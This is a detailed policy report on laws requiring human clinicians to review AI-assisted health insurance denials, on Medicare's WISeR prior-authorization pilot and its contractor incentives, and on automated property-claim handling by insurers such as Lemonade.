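California required clinicians to decide denials based on medical necessity before it legislated on AI. The California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1120*, lists this requirement as existing law, and the surviving state claim against Cigna is based on it. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, added rules for software. Under it, an AI system, algorithm or other tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

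An insurer can still use software to sort requests, summarize records and recommend a result. The software must use the patient's own clinical information and cannot rely solely on group data. The insurer must periodically review the software's performance, and regulators can inspect the software. When the insurer denies, delays or modifies a request, it must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

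Regulators can fine an insurer for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Managed Health Care would audit denial rates and could decide the size of fines. The same part of the code gives insurers five business days to decide ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the review itself. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the official guidance for the insurers that department regulates, largely restates the statute and explains federal rules against discrimination. It doesn't set a minimum review time either.

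### How other states word the duty

Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, find that the 2026 laws on insurers share one principle: an insurer cannot deny care based on AI alone. Several states require considerably more.

Iowa and Nebraska require close to the minimum. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend* (2026), Iowa lets AI do the initial review of a request, but AI cannot be "the sole basis for a decision to deny, delay, or downgrade" a request that depends on medical necessity. An earlier bill in the Iowa Legislature defined downgrading as treating an urgent request as a standard one or substituting a lower level of care. A qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make the denial, and the insurer must attest to that person's qualifications. Nebraska also uses a sole-basis test, according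 to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139*, due to take effect in January 2027, adds an explicit approval step by barring insurers from basing a denial "solely on the output of an artificial intelligence system without human review and approval". The reviewer must be a licensed or regulated professional competent in the clinical issues, and the insurer must also review the plan's terms.

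Georgia's law, which starts the same month, was reworded in a similar way. An earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*, said AI could not be the sole basis of a denial. The final text, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, requires a person to conduct "a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates" before software can issue a denial. It also forbids software to supersede the peer's judgment. The statute requires only that the peer participate, although Silverboard and colleagues describe this as review and approval by a licensed provider.

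From January 2027, Utah's *S.B. 319* will require anyone reviewing a proposed denial to use "independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Arizona passed nearly the same rule in 2025 and also requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually.

Alabama and Washington specify what the reviewer must consider. Alabama's law is stricter than a ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision, though commentators often describe it as another such ban. It requires that decisions "always be made by a licensed physician or other healthcare professional" (quoted in Mondaq), who must weigh any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances and the treating provider's advice. Washington's law, in effect since June 2026, lists the same three factors as California's: the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the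 patient's individual circumstances.

Texas has the strictest law as written. Since 2025 it has barred companies that review medical necessity from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The law doesn't specify what a human reviewer must read.

### Thirty seconds with an AI summary

Suppose a doctor requests an MRI of a woman's back. The insurer's software finds no record of physiotherapy, recommends a denial and writes a half-page summary of her diagnosis, the request and the reason for the denial. Her file also contains a letter from her doctor explaining that she finished six weeks of physiotherapy at another clinic. A physician spends 30 seconds reading only the summary and signs the denial.

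| State | What the law requires | Is this review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Participation by a clinical peer | Yes on the wording, if the physician is a clinical peer |
| Colorado | Review and approval by a competent professional, and a review of the plan's terms | Uncertain, but probably yes if someone checked the plan's terms |
| Iowa, Nebraska | AI is not the sole basis | Uncertain |
| Arizona, Utah | Independent medical judgment | Uncertain |
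| Texas | Software does not make the denial "wholly or partly" | Uncertain |
| Alabama | AI's recommendation weighed against the patient's circumstances and the provider's advice | No |
| California, Washington | Review of the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances | No |

The physician fails the test in California, Washington and Alabama because he never considered the treating doctor's recommendation. Whether he failed would be less certain if the summary had accurately reproduced the doctor's reasons and the patient's history. The insurer could then argue that he had reviewed them by reading the summary, since California's statute does not explicitly require him to open the chart.

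In Iowa and Nebraska, the insurer would argue that the software was not the sole basis for the denial because a physician also made a judgment. The patient would reply that the software supplied every fact and the only reason, and that the physician merely agreed. Both readings of "sole basis" are plausible, so the phrase is a poor test of human review.

The Utah and Arizona wording is better, but an insurer's compliance is hard to check. One physician may look at the summary, apply what he knows about back pain and reach the same conclusion as the software, while another may just accept the recommendation. Their files would look identical, so an investigator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as time per case or how often each physician disagrees with the software.

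The history of the Texas bill supports both sides. As first filed, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* used the sole-basis test. A Senate committee substituted a much stricter version, *S.B. No. 815* (2025), which would have barred the use of software to suggest, recommend or "assist in making" a denial. Legislators dropped those words before passing the bill, and an insurer would cite this as evidence that they meant to allow recommendations. But legislators kept the word "partly" and defined an automated decision system to include one that only suggests or recommends. A patient could therefore argue that the software partly made the decision if the physician adopted its reason without checking anything else.

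Courts may also require more review than the text spells out. In the Cigna case, Judge Drozd refused to treat pushing a button as a medical director's decision, although the plan did not specify how long or how carefully the director had to look. A Georgia judge could take the same view of "participates". In Colorado, the legislature warns in its opening declaration against denials without "meaningful human oversight", which would help a patient argue that a glance does not count as a review.

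Some bills would specify what the clinician's review must involve. Louisiana's would have required a physician to review all of the patient's medical records and sign the denial. It failed in 2026, as did Florida's HB 527, a broader bill on insurance claims. Pennsylvania's would require a provider to read the clinical records, document the assessment and judge independently of the AI, but National Law Review reports that the House version had stalled by May. By contrast, Oklahoma's pending bill would require a qualified person to review each decision but would not stop that person from relying on the AI's output, according to Mondaq.

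The California, Colorado, Georgia and Texas statutes set no minimum time per case, no daily caseload limit and no test of whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations. A physician who spent 30 seconds on each case could sign 960 denials in an eight-hour day. California and Colorado require insurers to check the software's performance, but an insurer could satisfy that duty without measuring how often its physicians catch the software's errors.

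### Approvals, administrative denials and downcoding

Nearly all of these laws let software approve requests on its own. California's ban on automated decisions covers only denials, delays and modifications, and Colorado expressly permits AI to help with "expedited approvals". Insurers were already using AI far more for approvals than for denials, so the laws mostly match what they were already doing.

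Most of these laws also leave out administrative denials. According to KFF, they generally cover decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary for a particular patient, and may not cover a decision that the plan excludes the treatment altogether. This is sensible when the question is purely factual, such as whether the patient was a member on the day of treatment. But insurers have some choice in how they describe a denial. Cigna called van Terheyden's vitamin D test "not medically necessary", which would bring the denial under a law like California's. If another insurer's software rejected the same claim because "this diagnosis code is not accepted for this test", the insurer would argue that no clinician had to review it. To stop this, a regulator would have to examine the reason for the denial as well as the insurer's label for it.

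These laws usually don't cover downcoding either, because the insurer accepts that the patient needed care and disputes only how much to pay for it. Indiana is an exception. Since July 2026, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) has forbidden insurers to use an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical necessity grounds unless someone reviews the patient's medical record. Silverboard and colleagues say that a healthcare professional must do this review, but the statute allows any "employee or contractor of the insurer" to do it, including a certified coder or a clerk with no training.

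The words "based on medical necessity" may limit the Indiana rule more than its supporters expect. Insurers often lower the level of an office visit because the note doesn't show enough complexity, and they could argue that this is a coding question, not a medical necessity one. A separate clause helps by banning downcoding based solely on the diagnosis code, whether by a person or a program. Doctors can also appeal similar downcoded claims in batches, which makes small underpayments worth contesting.

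Indiana applies a matching rule to hospitals and doctors, who cannot use an automated tool to submit a claim unless a provider or someone else involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. On its face, this prohibits submitting even a simple outpatient claim that the tool coded with high confidence, unless a person has reviewed it. However, the act doesn't define that review, and it excludes Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Its definition of a health plan doesn't appear to cover Medicare either.

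Illinois will have a broader downcoding rule from January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* allows software to flag claims, but requires each downcoding decision to be "made or reviewed by a natural person" who follows the official CPT guidelines. That person must consider the information submitted with the claim, which may not include the medical record. If the doctor disputes the result, a different person with experience of providing that kind of care must examine the records. Other states were considering downcoding bills in March 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026).

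### Plans that state laws do not reach

These statutes could give little help to Gene Lokken's family or to Medicare Advantage members generally, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. California's regulator told insurers that the state's new 2024 health laws did not apply to Medicare Advantage unless otherwise noted in its letter, *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (Phillips, 2024).

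Federal rules give those members similar protection. Regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar a plan from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A physician or other appropriate health professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity. The 2024 guidance gives an example that closely resembles nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, but it cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. The guidance does not specify how much a prediction may influence the people who schedule the reviews.

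The other federal programmes have less detailed rules. Medicaid requires its private plans to have "an individual" with appropriate expertise decide denials, but KFF notes that Medicaid's regulations don't mention AI. Traditional Medicare, which seldom requires prior authorization, is testing AI-assisted review in six states through a pilot called WISeR.

The largest gap in the state laws is self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays workers' claims itself and hires an insurer to administer the plan. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. ERISA lets states regulate the policies that insurers sell but does not let them treat a self-funded plan as an insurer. California's SB 1120 therefore protects workers whose employer bought insurance but not those in a self-funded plan, even if the same company administers their coverage. Illinois's downcoding act expressly excludes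 self-funded plans.

Drozd's reasons for letting California's older clinician rule stand in the Cigna case should also protect SB 1120 when an employer buys a policy, but they don't help workers in self-funded plans. ERISA entitles those workers to a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department has not said how that requirement applies to AI. They can also sue the people who run the plan for failing to act in members' interests, though KFF says such suits against employers over health plans have not succeeded.

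### The regulators' model bulletin and federal pre-emption

Many state insurance departments have relied on guidance instead of new legislation. In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. The bulletin applies to every kind of insurance that states regulate, and covers activities from designing and pricing policies to paying claims. Insurers must ensure that AI-supported decisions comply with existing law, keep written policies and controls for their AI systems, and be ready to show regulators how they test those systems and supervise vendors.

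The bulletin doesn't reserve any decision for a clinician. The American Medical Association points out that such bulletins set expectations and are not enforceable as law, although a regulator can enforce the underlying statutes. Consumer groups have supported a binding national model, which health insurers have resisted. At a 2025 meeting of state legislators who specialize in insurance, industry representatives called a proposed model law on AI in claims premature.

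The federal government may override some of these state laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution displaces it. The administration then proposed that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws while keeping general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. Silverboard and colleagues wrote in late May 2026 that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare. KFF wrote the same month that it was unclear whether federal law could displace state consumer protections for insurance claims.

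States kept legislating anyway, and Colorado's law won approval in June. For laws due to start in late 2026 and 2027, the wording may matter as much as the politics, because laws that don't name AI are more likely to survive an act of Congress aimed at AI regulation than laws that do. California's older rule applies equally to software, clerks and nurses without the right expertise, so it is hard to describe as an AI law. Arizona's legislators began with a bill about AI and ended with one that requires the medical director to exercise independent judgment, whatever the source of the recommendation.

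States could also invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally protects state insurance laws from federal statutes that do not specifically concern insurance. Congress could avoid that obstacle by mentioning insurance in the new law.

### Benefits, costs and evidence

Supporters of these laws argue that a patient's case may depend on facts the software never received, and that a licensed clinician should be accountable for refusing care. The California Medical Association, which co-sponsored SB 1120, told West Hawaii Today that AI should not harm or replace the relationship between doctor and patient. Many insurers should also be able to comply at fairly low cost. Few companies in the NAIC survey were using AI to deny prior authorization requests, and many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical questions.

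If a real review takes five minutes and $12.50 of a physician's time, an insurer that issues 100,000 medical necessity denials a year would pay $1.25 million for reviews. The $12.50 is small compared with the price of an MRI scan but large compared with the price of a routine blood test. For cheap tests, an insurer might save money by paying the claim, or it might relabel the denial as administrative to avoid the review. Review can also delay decisions if there are too few physicians, although software can keep approving straightforward requests in the meantime. If the insurer hurries the physicians to meet its deadlines, the reviews will be less thorough.

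The more serious objection is that insurers can still wrongly deny many requests when a clinician is involved. In June 2019, Medicare Advantage already required a health professional to review medical necessity denials. The inspector general later re-examined a sample of prior authorization denials from that month and found that 13 percent were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The requirement might have reduced the error rate, but a state that passes a similar law cannot assume that wrong denials will become rare.

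There is little evidence on whether the newer laws have changed anything. Silverboard and colleagues and National Law Review describe what the laws require but report no fines and no change in denial rates. Better data may come from Maryland, where insurers must report their adverse decisions every quarter and state whether they used AI to make them. The state's insurance commissioner can investigate a significant increase. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI "aided". That percentage will depend heavily on how "aided" is defined, since an insurer could report nearly all its denials if it counts AI summaries but very few if it counts only AI recommendations.

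A fall in denials after a law took effect would not prove that the law caused it, because insurers also change their policies for other reasons. Since ERISA exempts self-funded plans from these laws, researchers could compare one company's denial rates in a state for the members it insures with its rates for members of the self-funded plans it administers. If denials fell only among the insured members, the law would be the most likely explanation. If they fell equally in both groups, the company might have adopted the new procedure for everyone, or the law might have had no effect. Researchers would also need to recheck a random sample of denials, since a lower denial rate could mean fewer mistakes or just more approvals.

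## Medicare's WISeR pilot: a clinician must confirm every denial

State laws on clinician review mainly restrain insurers, which save money when they deny care. In traditional Medicare, the federal government has begun paying private companies a share of what their denials save, under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who want to perform certain procedures have had to ask one of these companies for approval first or let it check the claim before Medicare pays. The company's software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician must review every denial. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

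### Which services need approval

Each state has one contractor. CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* lists Cohere Health for Texas, Genzeon for New Jersey, Humata Health for Oklahoma, Innovaccer for Ohio, Virtix Health for Washington and Zyter for Arizona.

The pilot covers 13 services, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. The list also includes skin substitutes for chronic wounds in some states. CMS looked for services that have published coverage rules, are rarely urgent and seem prone to waste or fraud.

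The case for closer checking is strongest for skin substitutes. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationally on the listed services in 2024. By then, average spending per skin substitute service had risen to $21,200, from about $2,300 in 2019.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) credits the agency's earlier use of prior authorization with helping to cut half-yearly spending on a group of outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, from $51 million to $35 million over four years. An evaluation of a similar programme for routine ambulance trips found no harm to the quality of patients' care or their access to it. Neither programme paid its reviewers a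 share of the savings.

### From the request to an appeal

A doctor sends the patient's records to the contractor, directly or through the company that processes Medicare claims in the region. The contractor confirms that the service, doctor and patient fall within the pilot, then compares the records with Medicare's coverage rules. CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approval wherever possible. The contractor normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.

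An approval is provisional. Medicare will pay if the claim meets the coverage and documentation rules and the doctor bills it correctly, with a tracking number that links the claim to the approval. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) warns contractors that the Medicare system can take 24 to 36 hours to create that number.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times, and each time can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the contractor. She can appeal only after she has treated the patient, submitted the claim and had Medicare deny it. She must also warn the patient before treatment that Medicare is not expected to pay. That warning usually leaves the patient responsible for the bill, so patients who cannot take that risk never reach the appeal stage.

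Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* states that a clinician or clinical reviewer examines each of these claims. CMS therefore requires human review even for claims that Medicare pays, whereas it requires human review only for denials when doctors ask in advance.

### The clinician's licence and the audits

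CMS describes the required clinician in several ways. In the request for applications, it asks for "relevant clinical expertise" in the service and gives the example of a board-certified orthopaedic surgeon reviewing resubmitted requests for knee arthroscopy. The payment fact sheet refers to an "appropriately licensed" clinician or clinical reviewer.

Neither the fact sheet nor the FAQ requires the reviewer to be a physician, so a nurse with suitable experience could apparently deny a surgeon's request. Illinois's clinical peer rule is stricter on this point. The two documents also don't set a minimum time per case or require the reviewer to open the full record.

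CMS is also inconsistent about what the clinician does. In the fact sheet, CMS says the clinician's task is to "confirm" that a request fails Medicare's criteria, which suggests that someone or something else has already reached that conclusion. In the FAQ, CMS says that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", makes any recommendation against approval. Because of automation bias, a clinician who starts with the records is more likely to notice the software's mistake than one who starts with a proposed denial.

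CMS audits whether contractors' decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and the results count towards each contractor's quality score. It can conduct a comprehensive audit every year and smaller ones when it suspects a problem. If it finds one, it can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove the contractor from the pilot.

These audits could catch wrong denials that no doctor or patient contests, if CMS samples denials at random. They would not show how much the clinicians contribute, since a contractor could pass an audit either because its clinicians catch the software's errors or because the software makes few. CMS also plans to count denials, resubmissions and reversals, but the measures it lists do not include how often clinicians override the software's recommendation.

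### How contractors earn money from denials

For each denied request that stands, CMS calculates the payment as follows:

payment = B × (1 − d) × r × q

B is the average amount Medicare spends in that region on an encounter involving the service. The discount, d, accounts for claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have denied anyway. The contractor's share of the savings is r, and q adjusts for the accuracy and speed of its decisions.

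Suppose an encounter costs Medicare $1,000, the discount is 3 percent, the contractor's share is 20 percent and there is no quality reduction. The contractor earns $1,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 × 1, or $194, for denying the request and nothing for approving it. In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, put the actual share at up to 20 percent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article that draws on the records CMS later released, puts it at up to 25 percent.

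CMS argues that several rules discourage wrongful denials. A contractor gets one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it pays to review every resubmission. It receives nothing if it later approves the request, and it must return the payment if the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal.

These rules work only when someone contests the denial. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies 100 requests, doctors get 70 of them approved on resubmission, and each second review costs $12.50. The contractor spends $875 reviewing those 70 again, but it still earns $5,820 on the 30 that the doctors abandoned, as much as it would have earned on 30 correct denials.

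The quality adjustment could reduce that profit, but EFF (2026) reports from the released records that low scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 percent. The cut can be expensive because it applies to all of a contractor's payments, but a contractor that increased its paid denials by 12 percent would still earn slightly more after a 10 percent cut (1.12 × 0.90 = 1.008). The possibility of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent.

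According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, CMS's own actuary, whose office estimates the cost of Medicare policies, warned that the contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and that patients could suffer. The newsletter opposes the pilot, but EFF also lists the actuary's estimates of the pilot's impact among the records. The warning is not evidence that any contractor acted on this incentive. CMS could have avoided the problem by paying the contractors as it pays its ordinary claims contractors, which receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide.

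Even if a contractor's clinicians never see the payment formula, the contractor decides how many clinicians to hire, how many cases each must finish, and whether to question those who approve too often. Any of these choices could leave clinicians without the time or authority Imsirovic considers necessary for meaningful review.

CMS also plans a "gold card" that would exempt doctors from review once contractors approve at least 90 percent of their requests. This would save careful doctors a lot of paperwork. But a contractor can't earn denial payments from exempt doctors, so it has a financial reason to keep doctors' approval rates below 90 percent.

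### What physicians changed in Texas

The Texas contractor, Cohere, is the source of the pilot's best-known figures. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62 percent of requests there won approval on first submission, rising to 84 percent after review by a physician at Cohere. It credits Washington Post Intelligence, part of *The Washington Post*. If both percentages count the same requests, then out of every 100:

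- 62 won approval at the first step
- physicians approved another 22
- 16 remained denied

Physicians would therefore have reversed 22 of 38 initial refusals, or about 58 percent. Published accounts differ on who or what made the first decision, which affects what this figure means. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) describes an "initial approval" followed by a physician's review of the rest. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* treats the figures as a comparison between the AI model and human reviewers.

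If software alone handled the first step, the physicians' review kept the denial rate at 16 percent instead of 38. Even so, 58 percent would not necessarily be an override rate, because software that can't match a record to the coverage rules may pass the case to a person without recommending a denial.

It's also possible that clinicians had already denied the 38 requests and that doctors resubmitted them with better records. In that case the 58 percent is closer to an overturn rate and is weak evidence about the software.

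The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that software is the first step. Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes Cohere as saying that it approves most online requests in real time, which would leave a physician no time to read the records. CMS's rules also bar a contractor from issuing a formal denial before a clinician's review, so software that initially refused a request would have to send it to a clinician. However, the phrase "first submission" suggests that a second submission followed. To settle this, Cohere or CMS would need to count software approvals, clinician approvals and resubmissions separately. Cohere referred Think Global Health's questions about the pilot's data to CMS, according to *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

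On either reading, the figures don't show how many of the 16 remaining denials were wrong. The approval rate was lower than in Medicare Advantage, where plans fully or partly approve more than 92 percent of requests. But CMS chose the pilot's services because it thought doctors were overusing them. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office that runs the pilot, said he expected some difference, particularly at the start.

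### Backlogs, blank letters and denial patterns

CMS was questioning contractors within weeks of the launch. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. The letters became public in October through EFF's lawsuit.

| Contractor | Problem CMS raised | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
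| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed a compressed start and technical faults; said clinical review was unaffected and that it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
| Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete decision letters; denial patterns that raised questions about compliance | None in the released letters |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released letters |

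Virtix acknowledged early problems to a public radio station and said that any pilot presents challenges, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

A denial letter that gives no reason weakens the main remedy for a wrong denial. For example, if the contractor doesn't say it wanted a record of six weeks' physiotherapy, the doctor can't know to send one. She may give up, and the contractor may keep its payment for the denial.

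The released records also include some denial counts. EFF reports that two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, which handles Washington, denied more than it approved. Cohere denied about one in six requests in Texas, according to the *Post*'s figures. Washington doctors may have sent weaker records or requested a different mix of services, and Medicare's coverage rules differ somewhat between regions. Still, the gap in denial rates is wide enough that CMS should have independent clinicians recheck a random sample of Virtix's denials.

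If Virtix followed the rules, a clinician reviewed each of those denials, but the review did not prevent a pattern that CMS found questionable. HEALTH CARE un-covered calls thousands of the pilot's denials inappropriate, but a count of denials cannot show that they were. Hanson notes that CMS's letters also don't show that patients lost necessary care.

Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington with severe back pain, sought a steroid injection that Medicare had previously covered for him without much delay. He was denied on 4 March, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that approval took another four weeks. The contractor may have corrected a mistake or received better records, but he spent those weeks in pain either way.

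Other patients waited because of administrative failures that no clinician's review could have prevented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously been completed in about two weeks. Arizona doctors received approvals but not payment, because Medicare requires a tracking number that often arrived days after approval.

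About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Ohio doctors still complained of long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number.

### Fewer procedures, needed or not

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first independent estimate of the pilot's effect in October 2026, in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. The study drew on more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures funded the study.

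Neprash and Barnett compared the monthly number of encounters before the launch (2024 and 2025) and after it (January to June 2026). They measured how much more the number changed in the six pilot states than in the rest of the country, which removes any trend that affects the whole country equally.

| Service | Change in monthly encounters, relative to other states | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
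| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% |
| Other listed services | −56.3 | −19.5% |

The researchers found no significant change in services that did not need approval, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. That makes it more likely that the pilot caused the reductions, because a general decline in medical care use in the six states would probably have affected those services too.

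The study cannot show whether the missing injections were wasteful or necessary, which Neprash described as the key unanswered question. The totals also don't separate denials from cases in which doctors stopped offering the injections because of the paperwork.

Some of the missing procedures may only have been delayed. If every procedure in a state moved back by four weeks, about four of the study's 26 weeks of procedures would fall after June, and the state would record a reduction of roughly 15 percent even if every patient was eventually treated. Delay is unlikely to explain the whole result, since Cohere's chief medical officer said that most approved requests in Texas got an answer the same day. Data from later in 2026 should help, because volumes would recover if patients had only waited.

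To find out whether the pilot denied necessary care, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denied requests, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage. They would also need to look at patients whose doctors never requested approval, since a sample of denials would miss them.

### The pilot's position in December 2026

The pilot was still running at the beginning of December, although its opponents in Congress had tried to repeal it and cut off its funding. EFF's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit on 25 March, seeks records about the pilot rather than an end to it, and CMS has been releasing the records in batches.

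The legal argument for repeal came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In May, the GAO concluded that CMS had created a "rule" and should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. It also found that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the contractors. The GAO's findings did not halt the pilot, but they let Democrats seek a repeal vote that could not be filibustered. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal.

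The attempt to defund the pilot had some Republican support. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funds for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot in place. Hanson reports that the stopgap expires on 11 December and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. They could then put the ban in another spending bill, but the president, whose administration created the pilot, could veto it.

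CMS has considered expanding the pilot. An internal planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulance transport as possible additions, some of which would need urgent decisions. CMS originally justified the pilot partly on the grounds that the services it covered could safely wait. If a contractor took 23 days to send a decision letter about cancer treatment, the patient could suffer serious harm even if the letter approved it.

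## Property and workers' compensation claims: licensed adjusters and automated decisions

Adjusters usually decide property and workers' compensation claims, and they work under looser rules than the clinicians who review health claims. In many states an insurer's own adjusters need no licence, and several states have long let software alone settle claims for phones and other portable electronics.

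### What an adjuster decides

An adjuster works out whether the policy covers the loss and, if so, how much the insurer owes. In the flooded kitchen, coverage may depend on the cause, because home policies commonly cover a burst pipe but not a slow leak the owner ignored for months. The adjuster then prices the repair and subtracts the deductible, the part of the loss the owner bears. NAIC's *Adjusters*, a chapter of its licensing handbook for state regulators, says adjusters also inspect damage, examine documents and often negotiate the settlement.

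Workers' compensation pays for medical care and part of a worker's lost wages after an injury on the job, regardless of fault. In these claims, the adjuster must also decide compensability, meaning whether the injury arose from the work.

Mondaq's *AI In Insurance Claims And Legal Practice* lists four common uses of AI by insurers: analysing coverage, valuing claims and setting money aside for them, detecting fraud, and predicting how lawsuits will end. Valuation mistakes are the easiest to miss. If software prices a kitchen repair at $9,000 and a proper repair costs $14,000, the owner receives a payment and may never learn that it was $5,000 short. The underpayment is an adverse decision, but an insurer that sends only outright denials to an adjuster would not catch it.

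### Lemonade and the case for paying small claims automatically

Lemonade, an American company that sells renters, home, car and pet insurance, has built its business around automated claims handling. A customer describes the loss in an app. Software compares it with the policy, runs fraud checks, and either pays or passes the claim to a person. This took three seconds in a 2016 claim for a stolen coat, which Lemonade publicized widely.

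In its 2020 share prospectus, Lemonade said the software handled about a third of claims with no person involved, "paying the claimant or declining the claim". That proportion has probably risen since. After public criticism in 2021, however, the company said it never let AI reject claims. The two statements could both be true if fixed rules, such as a check for losses smaller than the deductible, had been declining claims and Lemonade did not count those rules as AI.

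Insurers argue for automatic payment mainly because of cost. Suppose one in 20 claims is invalid. If an adjuster's review costs $30, reviewing 100 claims of $200 each would cost $3,000 and save at most $1,000. If the claims were for $20,000 each and a review cost $500, reviewing 100 of them would cost $50,000 and could save $100,000. Customers with small claims also get their money sooner when no one reviews them.

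This calculation supports automatic payment but not automatic denial. An insurer that corrects a wrong denial has to pay the claim, so reviewing denials always loses the insurer money. The customer gets the benefit, so a rule may be needed to make insurers review denials.

Lemonade's *LMND Shareholder Letter Q4 25* gives a cost per claim of $14 in 2025, down from $44 in 2021, and credits AI for much of the progress. The figure appears in a passage about pet insurance, which produces many small claims, so it may not hold for house fires. IMD's *Lemonade*, a business school case study, reports that the company's net loss ratio, roughly the share of premiums it pays out in claims, fell from 97 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2025. That is some evidence against runaway overpayment, but higher prices or more wrongful denials would also lower the ratio.

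Neither figure measures errors. Regulators publish complaint counts for each insurer, but these don't separate automatic decisions from human ones. To find the error rate, Lemonade would need a blind recheck of an audit sample.

An insurer also has to choose carefully which amount it uses to decide whether a claim is small. If it uses the software's valuation, a $6,000 loss that the software wrongly values at $900 will go through without review. The insurer can avoid this by using the amount the customer claims, as long as the software pays that amount in full, less the deductible, and sends every other claim to a person. Some customers will learn the limit and claim just below it, so the insurer would still need to check some small claims at random.

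### Who needs an adjuster's licence

The NAIC handbook distinguishes adjusters by whom they work for. As of 2020, 33 states licensed independent adjusters, who work for insurers under contract, but only 15 required a licence for staff adjusters, who are insurers' employees. Forty states licensed public adjusters, who represent policyholders. The numbers have changed a little since then. For example, Iowa began licensing both independent and staff adjusters in July 2025 and received more than 11,000 applications in the first 90 days, according to RegEd's *2025 Year-End Review*.

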